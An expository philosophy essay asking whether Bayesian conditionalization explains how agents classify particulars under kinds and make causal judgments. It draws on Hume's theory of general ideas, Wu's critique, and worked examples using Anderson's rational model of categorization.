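# Whether Bayesian conditionalization can capture how agents classify particulars under general kinds and apply causal concepts

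## What conditionalization does and what it must be given

Bayesian conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister and mathematician whose essay on chance appeared posthumously in 1763. Philosophers and statisticians treat the rule as a standard of rational belief. Over the past few decades, cognitive scientists have also used it to model how people actually perceive, learn and reason.

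Conditionalization governs how confident an agent should be in propositions. Many everyday propositions apply a general concept to a particular case, such as "this animal is a dog," "this powder is a poison," or "this switch causes that light to come on." To make such a judgment, an agent must have the concept and recognize that the case falls under it. Sometimes the agent must also apply a general rule or think of an exception to one. It is disputed whether conditionalization accounts for any of these steps or only for the agent's confidence in the result.

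### Credences and the update

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The formal theory starts with a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is the way things are, and treats a proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. A coherent agent gives each possibility a credence of at least 0, makes these credences sum to 1, and gives each proposition the sum of the credences of the possibilities in it. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of alternatives over which it spreads its credences.

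Now suppose the agent learns E and nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the change that should follow into simple steps. The agent drops to zero every possibility that E rules out. It multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, and then recomputes its credence in each proposition by addition. In a formula, for any proposition A,

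P_E(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

where P stands for the old credences, P_E for the new ones, and P(E) must be greater than zero. The right-hand side is the old credence in A given E, for short P(A | E). The credences before the update are the prior, and those after it the posterior.

To work out a posterior, people usually turn to Bayes's theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, and P(E | H) is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The theorem and the rule are easy to confuse. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), points out that the theorem relates credences an agent holds at the same time, whereas conditionalization relates earlier credences to later ones. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem at every moment and still respond to evidence wrongly.

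For example, a woman sees an animal at the edge of a field at dusk. Her credence is 0.5 that it is a dog, 0.3 that it is a fox and 0.2 that it is a cat. Then it barks. She thinks a dog would bark in this situation with probability 0.6, a fox with probability 0.2 and a cat with probability 0.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a bark | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
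| Fox | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 0.36, which is P(E), her earlier credence that the animal would bark. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the last column.

The prior can matter a great deal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Bayesianism gives the example of a man who takes a blood test for a disease that 2.5% of people have. The test errs 5% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. When his result comes back positive, his credence that he is ill should rise from 0.025 to only about 0.33, because healthy people are so numerous that false positives outnumber true ones by about two to one.

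### What an update leaves as it was

Before hearing the bark, the walker gave credence 0.30 to the animal being a dog that barks and 0.06 to it being a fox that barks. The ratio of dog to fox is five to one both before and after she hears the bark, because both possibilities include the bark and hearing it gives her no new reason to favour either.

The same holds of every credence conditional on what the agent has learned. After the update P_E(E) is 1, so

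P_E(A | E) = P_E(A and E) / P_E(E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A | E).

The walker therefore already had a credence of 0.83 in a dog given a bark before the animal made a sound. The update made this conditional credence unconditional, relying on an opinion she already held about what a bark would show. Updating on E can change her credence in A conditional on something else, B, but the new value is always her earlier P(A | B and E). Jeffrey's rule, which extends conditionalization to cases where the agent is not certain of the evidence, also holds fixed the credences conditional on that evidence.

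Conditionalization also leaves the list of propositions unchanged, because it assigns new credences only to propositions that already had credences. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows*, imagines someone who classifies people's politics as liberal, centrist or conservative, and who divides their credence among these three possibilities for a friend called Jan. On learning that Jan is not conservative, this person should divide all their credence between liberal and centrist in the same proportion as before. If the list doesn't include the possibility that Jan is an anarchist, conditionalizing on evidence about Jan cannot add it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is most naturally read as a norm for changing credences, not for forming them. However, de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that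 orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate propositions an agent has only just come to entertain.

Conditionalization also keeps the meanings of propositions fixed. Rescorla introduces the formalism with a die, where the possibilities are the numbers 1 to 6 and the hypothesis that the player rolls an even number is the set {2, 4, 6}. If the die is fair and the agent learns that the number is greater than 3, the credence in "even" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because two of the three remaining possibilities, 4 and 6, are in the set. Whoever wrote down the set had already classified 4 as even, and the calculation only adds up the credences of the set's members.

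Likewise, the walker can have any credence in "This is a dog" only if the possibilities in which the animal is a dog are already separated from those in which it is something else. Hearing the bark shifts credence from one set of possibilities to the other, but it does not create the division between them.

This need not be a problem for Bayesians. Some subjective Bayesians, who allow an agent any coherent prior, compare their theory to deductive logic, which nobody faults for not supplying the premises of an argument. They use the comparison to defend leaving the prior credences open, but it seems to apply to the propositions that have those credences too. This is a fair defence of conditionalization as a rule for updating credences, but it doesn't help someone who hoped the rule would also explain how the agent came to be thinking about dogs.

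### Kinds, concepts and ways of classifying

A kind, which psychologists mostly call a "category", is a general class, such as dog or poison, under which particular things can fall. An agent has a concept of a kind when it can think of things as belonging to that kind. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, report that cognitive scientists broadly agree that a concept is a mental representation that picks out a category, but on little else. Classification is judging that a particular thing belongs to a kind. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, describes it as treating different things as the same, as when an animal recognizes a new substance as edible and so groups it with other edible things, which may look and smell nothing like it. Agents use classification to recognize things and to draw inferences about them. For example, a walker who judges that an animal in a field is a dog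 can expect it to have an owner.

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people classify things under kinds. People may apply a rule that sets conditions for membership, as the rules of baseball do for a strike. Or they may compare each new thing with a prototype, which summarizes the features typical of a kind, or with exemplars, which are remembered members of the kind. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* gives the family pet and Lassie as exemplars of "dog". There is evidence for each account, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* leaves open whether prototypes or exemplars alone could explain all the experiments, adding that theory may need both. People also use what they know about causes. For example, they know that someone with flu has a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose.

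Classification concerns what an agent's attitude is about, and it differs from all-or-nothing belief, which philosophers sometimes call "categorical belief". All-or-nothing belief is the attitude of simply believing something, as opposed to being 83% confident of it. The walker classifies the animal as a dog even if she has a credence of only 0.83 that it is one. Someone can also believe outright that it will rain tomorrow without sorting any particular thing into a kind. Bayesians have long debated whether a high enough credence amounts to belief, and many of them regard the question as secondary. Whatever the answer, the walker still needs the concept of a dog to have the credence.

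### A norm for belief and a description of minds

Bayesian epistemology is about how credences ought to change. Its defenders argue, for instance, that an agent who plans to update other than by conditionalization can be offered a series of bets that it regards as fair but that together guarantee a loss. Such arguments concern which credences an agent should end up with, not the mental process that produces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credences should change as if the agent had gone through the zeroing and rescaling, and other procedures can have the same effect.

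Bayesian cognitive science makes a claim about actual minds. A modeller posits a prior and a set of likelihoods, computes the posterior, and compares it with what people do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most Bayesian models of cognition belong to what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level of explanation, which identifies the problem a mind has to solve and what would count as solving it. Marr distinguished this from the algorithmic level, which gives the steps by which the mind solves the problem. Advocates of Bayesian models do not suppose that people work through Bayes's theorem whenever they face an uncertain question. They think that whatever the real mechanism is, its output has to fit that of a successful model.

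Computing a posterior exactly can require summing over so many hypotheses that no physical system could finish in a reasonable time. Statisticians therefore use approximations, particularly algorithms that, after enough draws, sample each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Some psychologists suspect that people do something similar. This would explain why people who judge an answer to be 80% probable tend to give it about 80% of the time, even though always giving it would make them right more often.

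Philosophers disagree about how much a good fit shows about the mechanism. Ned Block cites an experiment in which researchers split the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low, much as a gambler following decision theory would choose. Since pea plants have no nervous system, Block concludes that minds too might behave in a Bayesian way without representing probabilities. Rescorla agrees that the plants have no credences but resists the conclusion. On Rescorla's view, sensitivity to the odds is poor evidence of credences. Explanatory success is better evidence, and models of perception have a lot of it. For example, the assumption that objects usually move slowly explains a range of motion illusions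 that previously had no single explanation.

That reply looks strong for perception. It is weaker for classification, since Rescorla also grants that few Bayesian models outside perception and motor control have been as successful, even if they often do better than their non-Bayesian rivals.

### What it would be to capture a classification

The claim that conditionalization "captures" how people classify things can therefore have several meanings, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not support it in another.

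To say that the rule "captures" a classification can mean that it gives the right probability for it. Given the walker's prior and likelihoods, she ought to have a credence of 0.83 that the animal is a dog. If a psychologist finds that people in the walker's position report something near 0.83, she has shown that the rule captures their judgments in this sense, whatever produced them.

It can also mean that the rule describes how the agent arrives at the classification. After hearing the bark, the walker may have weighed three hypotheses against each other, or she may have been reminded of a neighbour's terrier and thought no further. Both processes could well lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one occurred. Establishing that some updating took place is not enough either, because she may have needed to do other things first, such as thinking of the fox as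 an alternative.

Finally, the claim can be about how the agent came to have the concept. The walker once had no concept of a dog, and now she has one. A model that begins with "dog" among its hypotheses does not explain this change. The omission may be hard to notice, because knowledge can be built into a model in less obvious ways than through the prior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that a system can also encode what it knows by limiting the hypothesis space, so that some hypotheses are never considered. Models of language learning usually do this by admitting only certain grammars as candidates.

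Critics have complained that Bayesian models explain nothing if they merely postulate their priors. Rescorla answers that every science has unexplained starting points. Darwin did not know how heredity worked, but natural selection still explained a great deal. That seems right, and it also applies to a postulated hypothesis space. A model that starts with the concept of a dog may explain very well how people use the concept. But it does not explain the concept itself, just as Darwin's theory did not explain heredity, which biologists had to work out separately.

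## Hume on general ideas, and the argument that updating leaves judgment out

Someone who has the concept of a dog can think about dogs in general, including dogs they have never met. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), tried to explain how people manage this when they have only met particular dogs. His explanation predates Bayes's essay by more than two decades and contains no probabilities, but many philosophers see his wider account of learning from experience as a forerunner of conditionalization. Wu (2026), in *Hume's Representational Conditions for Causal Judgment*, argues that Hume's account included the ability to bring particular things under general kinds and that Bayesian accounts leave it out.

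### How a particular idea comes to stand for a kind

The word "man" applies to men of every height and build, so it is not obvious what idea a person has in mind when using it. The idea might represent every possible size and quality at once, which seems to require an infinite mind, or it might represent no particular size or quality, as most philosophers before Hume had concluded. John Locke, for instance, thought that people form general ideas by abstraction. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that a person on this view starts with the idea of a particular horse, such as Bucephalus, and removes whatever distinguishes it from other horses. This leaves the general idea of a horse, and removing still more gives the idea of an animal.

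Hume sided with George Berkeley, who denied that anyone has ideas like these. Hume argued that every idea is of something particular. Nobody can think of a line without thinking of it as having a definite length, because the length is not separate from the line. Ideas are also copies of what people sense or feel, and everything people sense has a definite size and quality. Finally, a triangle with no definite proportions could not exist, and Hume held that nobody can clearly conceive of the impossible.

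Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, finds all three arguments unconvincing. The argument about the line works only if ideas are mental images, which a follower of Locke need not accept. Locke also thought that the mind builds abstract ideas out of copies, so they need not be copies themselves. Nor did he claim that any abstract object in the world corresponds to them. Collier thinks Hume still showed that people could think in general terms using only particular ideas, though not that they must.

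On Hume's account, the idea of a particular thing can stand for a whole kind through habit. When people notice a resemblance among several objects, they give all of them the same name. Later, hearing the name brings back the idea of one of these objects in full detail, together with a readiness to recall others as needed. The other ideas are present, in Hume's phrase, "only in power". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of a person who hears the word "dog" and thinks of Fido. The idea of Fido, which on its own would represent only Fido, can stand for all dogs because the person also associates the word with Spot, Rover and many others, and could think of them instead.

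In Hume's best example, someone hears the word "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal. This is true of the pictured triangle, but scalene and isosceles triangles immediately come to mind, and the person sees that the general claim is false. The philosopher John Tienson, whom Collier quotes, called this mechanism a "counterexample machine".

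The same picture can also serve for several words. An equilateral triangle an inch high will do for "figure", "rectilinear figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle", but a different habit goes with each word. Suppose someone looks at this picture and says that all regular figures have three sides. A square should come to mind and refute the claim. If the person says instead that all triangles have three sides, a square is no objection and should not come to mind. So we cannot tell from the picture alone which kind the person is thinking about. We would have to know which other cases they are ready to consider.

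Hume thought this readiness was imperfect. While people are still learning a word such as "figure", they may have to consider circles, squares and various triangles to understand what it covers. Even later, they may fail to think of the case that would refute a claim, particularly when the ideas are obscure or complicated, and Hume thought this failure caused much bad reasoning.

The same theory has to explain how people can attend to one feature of a thing and ignore the rest. Hume imagines someone looking at a globe of white marble, who cannot separate its colour from its shape because they see both together. Later the person sees a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, and notices that the white globe resembles each of them. The person can then think about the white globe's shape by thinking of the whole globe and attending to its resemblance to the black globe, or about its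 colour by attending instead to its resemblance to the white cube. A single object can therefore fall under many kinds without having a separable part for each.

This does not yet explain how a person who sees an unfamiliar animal classifies it as a dog. Collier proposes that the association also works in reverse. A word brings to mind the things to which people have applied it, so one of those things should bring to mind the word. Something new brings to mind the word whose remembered instances it most resembles.

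### The revival set and what selects from it

The Hume scholar Don Garrett used the term "revival set" for the ideas that a person is ready to call up in this way. In *Type Distinctions of Reason and Hume's Separability Principle*, Qu explains the reading with the marble globe: when someone considers it as white, it will bring white objects to mind, and when they consider it as spherical, it will bring spherical ones. The set consists of the ideas the person is disposed to revive, whether or not they are currently in mind, much as a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it.

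Garrett also used the revival set to explain classification. Hume held that a belief is livelier than a mere thought, meaning that it has more of the force that perceptions have. Weintraub (2022) reports in *A Neglected Aspect of Hume's Nominalism* that, on Garrett's reading, to judge that Fido is brown is to have a lively idea of Fido that belongs to the revival set of "brown". Locke could say more simply that the judgment pairs the idea of Fido with the abstract idea of brown, but Hume had given up abstract ideas.

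Weintraub finds a difficulty in this. If the name "Fido" stands for one fully detailed idea, that idea already includes a colour, say brown, and an idea of a brown dog does not belong to the revival set of "black". Then nobody who takes Fido to be brown could even imagine that Fido is black, but people plainly can. Weintraub's remedy is to find Hume a different account of names. The difficulty would be serious for anyone who wanted to build a Bayesian agent out of Humean ideas, because such an agent has to consider the same thing under rival kinds. The walker at dusk gave some credence to the animal's being a dog and some to its being a fox, which she could not have done if her idea of the animal had already been the idea of a dog or of a fox.

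Qu raises a different problem. Every triangle has three sides, and every closed three-sided figure has three angles, so "triangular" and "trilateral" have the same revival set, even though one concept seems to be about angles and the other about sides. The standard Bayesian formalism has the same limitation. If a proposition is just the set of possibilities in which it is true, then "this is triangular" and "this is trilateral" are the same proposition and must have the same credence.

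The most damaging objection is that Garrett's account of how the right cases come to mind is circular. According to Wu, Janet Broughton made this objection in 2000. To summon the relevant ideas from the revival set, the mind seems to need to know which ideas are relevant, but the revival set was meant to explain this kind of general knowledge.

Hume's triangle example shows why this is hard to avoid. Someone who has seen a thousand triangles has many ideas to draw on, and many of those are of equilateral triangles. Recalling another equilateral triangle would not correct the claim that all triangles have equal angles. The person has to recall a scalene one, and seems to recall it because it conflicts with the claim. But then something has already sorted the triangles into those that conflict with the claim and those that don't.

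Hume partly admitted the problem. He compared the habit to others that work without our knowing how, such as remembering a whole poem on hearing its first word, and added that resemblance helps one idea suggest another. But he also marvelled that ideas appear just when they become useful, and attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that nobody can explain. Mattey also notes that Hume does not explain why the habit recalls just the ideas that are needed.

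*Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance* (Baxter 2011) collects some related objections that older critics had made about resemblance itself. Norman Kemp Smith thought that nobody could recognize resemblances without already having general ideas. Edmund Husserl thought that Hume's account led to a regress. To tell the white globe's colour from its shape, a person must notice that the globe resembles the cube in one way and the black globe in another. But telling these two ways apart would require noticing how they resemble other resemblances, and so on without end. Baxter adds that the account leads to a contradiction. Hume held that the respect in which a thing resembles others is nothing over and above the thing. The white globe's colour and shape are then both just the globe, so the globe is both like and unlike the cube in the same respect.

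A defender of Hume could answer Broughton that triangles come to mind haphazardly, one after another, and the person checks each against the claim until one contradicts it. The person then doesn't need to know in advance which triangles are relevant. This makes the process slower and less reliable than Hume supposed, but that may not be an objection, since how easily people think of counterexamples is a question for experiment. But the check is itself a classification, because the person must recognize that the scalene figure in mind is a triangle and that its angles are unequal. The theory therefore still needs an account of how people recognize that a thing belongs to a kind.

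Wu replies that Broughton's objection concerns only the details of the mechanism, and that whatever the mechanism is, Hume's theory needs an organized store of ideas the mind can draw from, not just links between individual ideas. This seems right as a reading of Hume, but it weakens the contrast Wu goes on to draw with the Bayesians. If nobody can say how the relevant cases come to mind, then Hume has named an ability that the Bayesians omit but has not explained it either.

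### From expecting a burn to judging that fire burns

Hume's theory of causal learning starts with expectation, which is simpler than judgment. A person who has often seen one kind of event followed by another comes to expect the second on seeing the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hume's favourite case, in which someone sees one billiard ball rolling towards another and immediately believes that the second will move. The person does not need to construct an argument or recall past games. A child who shrinks from a flame and a dog that expects food at the sound of a bell form their expectations in a similar way.

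Wu calls this "causal inference" and contrasts it with "causal judgment", the explicit thought that one kind of thing causes another. Causal inference closely resembles conditionalization, because the expectations Hume describes grow stronger as the conjunction becomes more frequent and more uniform, just as the probability of a hypothesis rises with consistent evidence for it. Wu thinks causal inference and conditionalization are alike only in this respect.

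1. To judge that fire causes burning is to relate two general kinds, fire and burning.
2. To do this, a thinker must be able to classify particular events under those kinds, be ready to think of counterexamples, and be able to apply the general rule to particular cases.
3. Conditionalization only changes the probabilities of propositions that the thinker already has.
4. Conditionalization therefore models the expectation that this flame will burn, but not the judgment that fire causes burning.

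The opening premise is close to a definition, since Wu reserves "judgment" for explicit thoughts about kinds and sets aside what animals and infants can do. Judging that fire causes burning is more demanding than judging that a figure is a triangle, because the causal judgment connects two kinds of event across a gap in time and has to hold in new cases.

Wu uses Hume's text to support the next premise. If thinking in general terms requires a readiness to call up other instances, and causal judgment requires thinking in general terms, then causal judgment requires that readiness. This does not depend on Garrett's reconstruction of how it works. But the argument shows that judgment requires retrieval only if Hume was right about general thought, and Collier judged the dispute between Hume and Locke a draw. A person with Locke's abstract idea of fire could classify a new flame by checking its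 features, without being disposed to call up any other fire. So the premise is secure as a claim about Hume's theory but much less secure as a claim about what every thinker needs.

Even within Hume's theory, judgment requires at most a readiness to think of counterexamples, and that readiness may fail on a particular occasion. Someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and fails to think of a scalene one still judges, wrongly, that all triangles have equal angles. If judgment required the counterexample to actually come to mind, people would make far fewer mistaken generalizations.

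Readers of Hume also disagree about how much thought a general causal belief involves. Wu takes Hume's "general rules" to be higher-order principles by which people correct their hasty associations. Chamberlain (2024), in *Hume's "General Rules"*, reads them as quick, automatic causal beliefs that people can express only in generic sentences such as "birds lay eggs". If Chamberlain is right, Hume recognized beliefs that are general in content but arise without reflection. They fall between the dog's expectation and the considered judgment that Wu has in mind. They also tolerate exceptions, since people don't stop believing that birds lay eggs when reminded that cockerels don't. "Fire causes burning" is probably more like this than like a theorem about triangles, and a single counterexample may do little to weaken it.

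The premise about conditionalization is true, since an update takes its propositions as given, but this is just as true when the agent is only forming an expectation. To expect a burn from this flame, a child must respond to it as similar to earlier flames, although it may be smaller or bluer. In a Bayesian model of the child, the earlier events must be classed as instances of one type before they can count as evidence about the next. So if conditionalization leaves out the classification involved in judgment, it also leaves out the classification involved in expectation. Wu's conclusion that updating does not amount to judgment still stands, but the claim that updating captures expectation is too strong. The child and the scientist differ in whether they use the concepts of fire and burning explicitly, but both need some way of treating different fires as alike.

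Wu thinks the Bayesians left out two other parts of Hume's theory. Hume held that ideas must trace back to experience, so a person born blind cannot form the idea of a colour, whereas a Bayesian can put any hypothesis into the hypothesis space. Hume also held that beliefs have a felt force that moves people to act, and Wu denies that a number can supply that force. This second complaint is about what it is to believe something. So is Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which Wu discusses in a later version of the paper and which specifies when credences are steady enough to amount to all-or-nothing belief. Neither the complaint nor the theory explains how people decide what kind a thing belongs to.

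### A narrower claim and an example with two systems

In the April 2026 version, Wu concludes that the Bayesian formalism lacks the machinery for classifying things, finding counterexamples and applying rules. In the later version, Wu claims only that updating is not enough for these tasks, and allows that there may be Bayesian theories of how agents acquire the representations they need.

The narrower claim, that the update rule does not supply general kinds, is much easier to defend, because conditionalization is only one part of a Bayesian theory. A modeller can include "this is a fire" among the hypotheses, or use one hypothesis about fires in general and another about a particular fire. The formalism then represents how particular things fall under kinds, although the modeller supplied the kinds.

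The April version contains a reason to give up the broader claim. Wu discusses predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong, and describes the process as explicitly Bayesian. Wu also grants that its layered models partly restore the organized retrieval that Hume's theory requires. If so, the Bayesian formalism as a whole does not rule out such organization, although conditionalization alone does not provide it.

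To support the narrower claim, Wu imagines two systems that face the same task, in which a hidden bit decides whether the labels are flipped. Both systems learn the value of the bit from the evidence and report the same probabilities, but only one uses what it has learned when it classifies things.

Suppose, for instance, that the things are jars of powder labelled "safe" or "poison". If the bit is 0, every label is correct. If it is 1, someone has swapped the labels, so that every jar marked "safe" holds poison and every jar marked "poison" is harmless. Each system starts with a credence of 0.5 that the labels are flipped. Each then sees the result of a chemical test that is right 90% of the time. The tested jar says "safe", and the test finds poison. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the labels are flipped and 0.1 if they are not, so the credence that they are flipped rises to 0.9.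 A second jar marked "safe" also tests as poison, and the credence rises again:

P(flipped | both tests) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405 / 0.41 ≈ 0.988

Both systems conditionalize perfectly and reach a credence of 0.988. Each then receives a new jar marked "safe". System A uses its credence about the labels and classifies the powder as poison. System B has a fixed habit of going by the label, unconnected to its credence, so it classifies the powder as safe. Someone who saw only these credences could not tell which system to trust with the jars.

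People can behave like System B. A visitor from Paris may be certain that traffic in London keeps to the left and still look the wrong way when she steps off the kerb. More evidence about British traffic would not help her, since she is already certain. She has to apply what she knows to the street in front of her.

### What a decision rule adds

A Bayesian may object that the description of System B is incomplete. Besides the credence that the labels are flipped, a full Bayesian model specifies how the labels bear on what is in the jar, and it usually includes a decision rule for choosing actions given the agent's credences. Once these are in place, the Bayesian can identify exactly where System B goes wrong.

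How the theory distinguishes System B from System A depends on what else System B believes. Since a jar marked "safe" holds poison if and only if the labels are flipped, a coherent agent with credence 0.988 that the labels are flipped must have the same credence that the new jar holds poison. If System B has a low credence that it does, its credences are incoherent, and we can distinguish it from System A without mentioning decisions. Wu's example is more interesting if System B is almost certain that the jar holds poison but classifies it as safe anyway. In that case the fault lies in its choice. A simple decision rule is to choose the more probable classification. A better rule also takes into account how bad each mistake would be. If mistaking poison for a safe powder is a hundred times worse than the opposite mistake, an agent should treat the jar as poison even at the start, when its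 credence that the jar holds poison is only 0.5.

This objection refutes the claim that the Bayesian formalism has no room for classification. It does not refute the narrower claim, because it relies on a decision rule, which is not part of conditionalization. Two agents can update in the same way but apply different decision rules, and an agent can update correctly without applying any. The example therefore shows that a series of correct updates does not guarantee the ability to classify, which is all that Wu's later version requires.

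System A also needs abilities that the decision rule doesn't supply. It can use the rule to classify a jar that says "safe" only after recognizing the thing as a jar and the marks on it as that word. The rule also applies only to options already listed. If the powder might be a harmless dye that ruins food, and nobody has listed that possibility, comparing the consequences of choosing "safe" or "poison" won't lead the agent to think of it. For that, the agent would need something like the readiness Hume describes to think of further cases.

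### Whether a norm owes us a psychology

A second reply to Wu is that conditionalization is a norm for credences, so it need not describe how people recognize fires. Wu accepts this. Even in the April version, Wu writes that blaming a formal norm for leaving out psychological detail would be a category mistake, and presents the paper as a history of what each successive theory kept and dropped. Read this way, the argument counts only against the view that people arrive at their judgments by updating, not against conditionalization as a norm. Many Bayesian cognitive scientists do not claim that people arrive at their judgments this way.

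But this reply is incomplete, because some of what Hume described looks like good reasoning and not just psychology. When the scalene triangle comes to mind, the person gives up the false belief that all triangles have equal angles, and does so for an excellent reason. Conditionalization cannot represent this change. A coherent agent already gives a credence of 1 to the claim that some triangles are scalene, because it is true in every possibility, and conditionalizing on it would leave every other credence the same. Such an agent would also have given a credence of 0 to the claim that all triangles have equal angles before thinking of any particular triangle. By this norm, the original belief was a mistake, but the norm cannot represent the step by which the person discovered the mistake.

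There is a similar gap with causal claims. Suppose a woman once passed her finger quickly through a candle flame without being hurt. An ideal Bayesian would have updated on this at the time, so remembering it later would not change its credences. The woman, however, has forgotten the incident and is now too confident that touching a flame always burns. When she remembers it, she becomes less confident, as she should. A Bayesian can treat the memory as new evidence, and conditionalization then determines how far her credence should fall, but it can do this only after she has remembered the incident.

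## Belonging to a kind as an unknown to be inferred

A Bayesian can answer part of this criticism by adding kinds to the things the agent is uncertain about. A forager who picks a mushroom sees its gills and stem but not its species. She can infer the species by treating it as a hidden variable, one that she never observes directly but that affects what she does observe. Conditionalizing on the features she sees then gives her a credence that this particular mushroom belongs to a general kind.

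### From features to a kind

Suppose only two kinds of mushroom grow in the forager's wood. One is poisonous and makes up 10% of the mushrooms, and the other is edible. White gills are common on the poisonous kind and rare on the edible one, while most mushrooms of both kinds have a ring around the stem. The forager picks a mushroom with white gills and a ring.

| Kind | Prior | White gills | Ring | Product | Posterior |
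|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.0855 | 0.70 |
| Edible | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0360 | 0.30 |

Her credence that the mushroom is poisonous rises from 0.1 to 0.70. The gills alone would have raised it to 0.68.

To do this calculation, she needed the two kinds, the priors and the four likelihoods, and she had to assume there were no other kinds. She also needed a reason to look at gills and rings rather than, say, the distance to the nearest oak. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the features are independent within each kind, so that a poisonous mushroom is equally likely to have a ring whether or not its gills are white. Finally, she had to recognize white gills when she saw them.

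She could have learned some of this from experience. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) describes a learner who has seen labelled examples of each kind. The learner uses these to estimate how common each kind is and how probable the new thing's features are within that kind, and then applies Bayes's theorem. Prototype and exemplar models amount to different ways of estimating the probability of the features. But the labels come from a teacher who already has the concepts of these kinds.

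### Letting the learner open new kinds

People also sort things that nobody has labelled. The psychologist John Anderson's rational model of categorization (1991) describes a learner who sorts things into clusters without knowing in advance how many clusters there are. Each new thing either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. Anderson treated a name such as "dog" as one more feature, so the learner predicts what a thing is called in the same way as they predict whether it barks.

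Suppose the learner has sorted n things so far. Before she looks at the next thing's features, the probability that it belongs to a cluster with n_k members is

P(join cluster k) = c × n_k / ((1 − c) + c × n)

and the probability that it belongs to a new cluster is

P(new cluster) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n).

The number c lies between 0 and 1 and is the prior probability that any two things belong together. If the learner has put three mushrooms in one cluster and one in another, and c is 0.5, both denominators are 2.5. The fifth mushroom then has a probability of 0.6 of belonging with the three, 0.2 of belonging with the one, and 0.2 of starting a new cluster. Large clusters therefore tend to grow. A lower c makes new clusters more likely. If c is 0.3, the probability of a new cluster is 0.37.

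The learner then looks at the features. Say the three mushrooms all have white gills and a ring, the single one has neither, and the fifth has white gills but no ring. If she starts with no opinion about how common a feature is within a cluster, and m of the cluster's n_k members have it, she should expect it in the next member with probability (m + 1)/(n_k + 2).

| Option | Prior | Likelihood of white gills, no ring | Product | Posterior |
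|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the three | 0.6 | 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.504 |
| Join the one | 0.2 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 | 0.044 | 0.233 |
| Start a new cluster | 0.2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.263 |

The modeller no longer has to supply the kinds, which is progress. This is consistent with the point that conditionalization never adds a proposition to the list, because the hypotheses in Anderson's model are all the possible ways of dividing the things into groups, and each has some prior probability from the start. The learner has an unlimited supply of unnamed kinds, and the evidence determines how many she uses. Statisticians had separately arrived at the same prior, which they called the Dirichlet process.

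The modeller still has to supply the features, and those features limit which kinds the learner can find. A learner who records only gills and rings may end up with a cluster that happens to contain all the poisonous mushrooms, but her model does not represent the difference between being poisonous and being edible.

### Sorting things one at a time

Following Anderson's model exactly would require considering every possible grouping, and ten things can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Anderson therefore proposed a shortcut: the learner puts each thing in its most probable cluster and never moves it again. The fifth mushroom would go with the three, although it is about as likely to belong elsewhere.

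Sanborn and colleagues tried two sampling methods that statisticians use to approximate a posterior. In Gibbs sampling, the learner has all the objects at once and goes through them many times, reassigning one at a time at random, with probabilities that depend on how the others are currently grouped. This suits someone sorting a pile of objects, but not someone who meets them one after another. The particle filter handles the second case. The learner keeps one or more groupings, called particles, and extends them at random as each new object arrives. A learner with one particle would put the fifth mushroom with the three only half the time, and would start a new cluster about a quarter of the time.

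These methods differ in how much the order of the examples matters. Order makes no difference in the exact model, but it affects how people group items. Anderson and Michael Matessa showed forty people sixteen items, arranged so that the first eight emphasized either one pair of features or another. Each person then divided all sixteen into two equal groups, and 62.5% did so by a feature that the early items had emphasized. When Sanborn and colleagues simulated the experiment, Anderson's shortcut produced this result every time, a filter with a hundred particles 52% of the time, and a filter with one particle 63% of the time.

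With forty people, the margin of error is about fifteen percentage points either way, so the close match between 62.5% and 63% may be partly chance. The data are precise enough to reject Anderson's shortcut, but not to choose between one particle and a hundred.

Experiments by David Smith and Paul Minda give better evidence against the shortcut. Each kind had one odd member that looked more like the other kind. People misclassified the odd members at first and later got them right, some sooner than others. A learner using Anderson's shortcut doesn't change in this way, because she keeps putting the odd member wherever she first put it. A learner with one particle will sometimes put the odd member in its own cluster by chance, and then tends to keep it there. The one-particle filter fitted people's answers better than the shortcut at all eighty parameter settings that Sanborn and colleagues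 tried.

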